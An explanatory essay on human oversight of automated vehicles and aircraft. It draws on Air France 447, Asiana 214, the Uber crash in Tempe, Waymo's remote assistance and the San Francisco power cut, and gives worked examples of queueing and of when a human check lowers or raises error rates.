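On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, because the speed readings no longer agreed. The captain had left for his rest a few minutes earlier, and the two co-pilots now had to fly by hand.

The aircraft was in steady flight, and correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute. If the pilots had held the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, very little would have happened. Instead, one pilot pulled the nose up and kept pulling for most of the rest of the flight. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all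 228 people on board died.

French investigators found that the co-pilots had not practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the danger back.

This is the kind of handover Bainbridge described, with no preparation and when something was already wrong. However, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the handover made an accident possible but not likely.

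### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana flight 214 were descending by eye towards San Francisco in a Boeing 777, with plenty of time and a clear view of the runway. They were too high for a normal approach when the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In that combination of modes, the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed, so the pilots had to move the throttles themselves.

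The pilots believed the autothrottle would still hold their selected 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots, and they started a go-around below 100 feet, too late to clear the sea wall before the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The autothrottle on this flight worked as designed, whereas at Amsterdam a sensor had failed. But its behaviour was difficult to learn, and the NTSB named the system's complexity and weaknesses in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training as contributing factors. Watching more closely for faults in the automation would have revealed none. The pilots needed either a better understanding of the modes or the habit of watching the airspeed whatever they believed the autothrottle was doing.

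### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the emergency braking fitted by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, to stop it interfering with Uber's own system, and was relying on the test driver to brake.

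The driver had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, mostly down towards a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop. The car was that far from the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before it hit her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

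It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and rarely checked the videos it recorded of its drivers. Going by Mackworth's results, one person watching a car that nearly always drives properly will miss things even without a phone to distract them.

A camera that detects when the operator looks away from the road might have prevented the crash in Tempe. It would not have helped the Air France pilots, who were attentive but had no training for what they saw. At San Francisco, a simpler autothrottle would probably have helped more than the camera or more training.

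### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies avoid some of these problems by having the car do all the driving and asking people only for advice. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use this advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists give a lorry information, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. If nobody answers, the lorry should still be able to leave the road safely.

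Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar arrangement in more detail. The software sends a request to a human agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even if it could confidently continue. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path round an obstacle. The software then determines whether to use the agent's answer. In one example, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

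Agents answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests by itself before they do. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, roughly one agent for every 43. Half work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and the police.

Some companies' remote staff only advise the car, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says Tesla's can also drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The report says all seven companies it covers refused to disclose how often their cars need help, and argues that this casts doubt on how autonomous the cars are.

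The staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the time people could be attending to Waymo's cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or about 267,000 hours if they average 15 miles an hour. Even if every agent were always busy, people could be attending to the cars for only about 4% of their driving time, so they are clearly not driving the fleet remotely. But that small share could include most of the difficult decisions, so the figure does not show how much safety depends on the agents.

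### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can make things worse, as happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The senator's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The agent's location makes the licence an unlikely explanation, and delay is also unconvincing. Waymo's typical signal delay is 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad, while a full answer takes seconds. A tenth of a second matters much less for identifying a stationary bus than for steering a car remotely. Human error is at least as likely, and five other vehicles also passed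 the bus.

Waymo and the other companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. This ability protects against a suggested path with a cyclist in it, because the car can detect the cyclist. It protects much less when the car requests a fact it could not establish itself.

Assistants can also do things the car cannot. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica that month, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

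Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record measures the safety of that combination, since its cars could ask for help throughout. But most of the record comes from ordinary days, when an assistant was available.

### The San Francisco power cut

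On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases they send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the cars sent far more requests than normal, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out while they waited for answers, which added to the traffic around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

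Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Not every stop was at a dark signal, because heavy traffic alone could hold a car for two minutes.

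The cars did well at most junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The telephone line for emergency crews also became overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to it and that one waited 53 minutes. From July 2026, a state law requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED.

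Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, although the software was designed to make a car wait for confirmation. Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They suited a small fleet in smaller power cuts, but Waymo said it had not yet adapted them to the current size of its fleet.

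Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to robotaxis that were blocking one another. A human assistant who handles one car's question at a time may not see that another car has to move first. Untangling the group is a supervisor's job, and adding more assistants would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Why the queue collapsed

A simple calculation shows how a staffing level can be generous on one day and hopeless on another. The fleet of 3,000 cars and the 70 agents are close to Waymo's figures, but the rest of the numbers are invented. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds:

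3,000 × 30/3,600 = 25 agents busy on average

If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents will usually be between about 15 and 35. The chance that all 70 are busy at once is less than one in a trillion. A manager looking at months of such data might reasonably think the company had too many agents.

Then the lights go out around 800 of the cars, and all 800 send a request at the same moment. The other 2,200 cars still need about 18 agents, which leaves 52 for the 800. Each agent takes 30 seconds per car, so the last car waits nearly eight minutes, and about 590 cars wait two minutes or more.

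The queue would clear if that were the end of it, but each car soon reaches another dark signal. Suppose it drives for three minutes between requests. The 52 agents answer 104 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 800/104, or about 7.7 minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving and half a minute with an agent:

waiting time = 7.7 − 3 − 0.5 = 4.2 minutes at every request

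For as long as the power is off, more than half of the cars are waiting in the queue at any moment. Blocked streets would make this worse, because each answer would take longer.

The company could double its staff to 140, which would be just enough in this example, but most of them would be idle on ordinary days. It could also have the cars send requests at only one dark signal in four. Requests would then total about 64 a minute, well within what 52 agents can handle.

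Waymo has mainly taken the second approach. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In effect, one person's judgement about the area replaces hundreds of separate answers. This removes the queue, but a mistake in that judgement would affect every car in the area.

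Simultaneous requests for help can have causes other than a power cut. A system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Past demand gives little warning of such events, for the same reason that miles driven without incident give little warning of a fault shared by a whole fleet.

### Clear roles and a rule for giving up

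Oversight has a better record where the person's task is small and defined in advance. When a crew lands in poor visibility, one pilot watches the instruments and calls out deviations, and the crew climbs away if it does not have the required view of the runway at a set height. The pilots do not have to form a general opinion of the autopilot. Similarly, in good weather the crew should go around if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land by a certain height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet.

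A rule that requires a go-around when speed, path or thrust is outside set limits catches errors even when nobody has understood their cause. The Asiana crew did not need to know why their throttles were at idle at 500 feet, because the aircraft's speed, path and thrust were already reason to go around. The same applies to the crew at Amsterdam. The crew-size experiment by NASA and the FAA suggested that a second trained person also helps.

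Crews often ignore the rule. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, found that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Nearly all of these end safely, so crews learn that continuing is fine. An airline can counter that lesson by reviewing its flight data and not penalising go-arounds.

### Watching the driver

Driver-monitoring systems are designed to prevent lapses of attention like the one before the Tempe crash. A camera tracks the driver's eyes or a sensor detects hands on the wheel, and the car gives increasingly urgent warnings if the driver stops paying attention. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down and stop.

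The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. They received nearly 4,000 attention reminders and responded to most within a few seconds, and over time they let fewer escalate. But some learned the timing of the reminders well enough to do other things in between. The system was very good at getting a response, but that is only part of getting a driver to watch the road. The test-track crashes showed that even a driver who is watching the road may leave the braking to the car.

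### When the machine guards the pilot

In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which reverses the roles so that a computer backs up the pilot. While the pilot flies, the computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up immediately and compares it with a stored map of the ground. Just before it would be too late to pull up, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The pilot can override it.

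In 2016 a trainee pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but it was the aircraft's automatic recovery system that pulled it out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Nobody can prove that a pilot would have died without it, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving at the ground.

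Boredom does not affect the computer's monitoring, and it can intervene whatever the reason the pilot has stopped flying. Its task is narrow enough for engineers to specify exactly. They set it to intervene later than almost any pilot would, so that it would rarely interrupt someone who was flying low on purpose. Pilots would soon be tempted to switch off a system that interfered often. The protection is as narrow as the task, and it would not have saved Air France 447, because a stalled aircraft cannot simply pull up.

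### When a person makes the system safer

A human check can add errors as well as remove them. If the machine's own choice is wrong with probability *m*, the person corrects a share *c* of the wrong choices, and the person spoils a right choice with probability *f*, then:

final error rate = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

As a made-up example, suppose a car's software would be wrong about one dark junction in 100. An agent corrects 95% of those errors but gives a wrong answer at one in 200 of the junctions the car had right. The error rate falls from 1% to about 0.55%, so the check is worth having.

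Engineers then improve the software until it is wrong only once in 1,000. With the same agent, the error rate is about 0.5%, five times the rate if the car never asked. A check that protects the public from an early version of the software can therefore make a later version more dangerous, even without counting the delays while cars wait for an answer. The remedy is for the car to ask only when the software is uncertain, because *m*, the software's error rate when it asks, is then high even if the car is usually right.

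A human overseer needs information or judgement that the machine lacks to catch many of its errors. A human agent who sees the same blurred image as the car may make the same mistake. A pilot looking out of the window at Austin could see an aircraft on the runway, which a landing beam would not reveal.

The person also needs enough time to notice, understand and act, or the machine has to reach a state in which it can safely wait. A car in front of an ambulance cannot safely wait, and neither can an aircraft at 30 feet. When a failure leaves only seconds, a dependable automatic response is a better defence than a warning to a person.

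Practice is the hardest condition to meet as machines improve, because real failures become too rare to learn from. Simulators can provide some of it if they include surprises and make people diagnose the problem as well as move the controls. Remote assistants have an advantage because each serves many cars and may answer more questions in a week than a standby driver faces in years. But a large power cut is as rare for a supervisor as an engine fire is for a pilot, so the company has to rehearse the response.

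Both *c* and *f* can be measured. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' ordinary work and count the mistakes. Waymo says it measures its agents' accuracy, samples their work and withdraws certification after errors. It has not published the error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often an answer like the one in Austin reaches a car.
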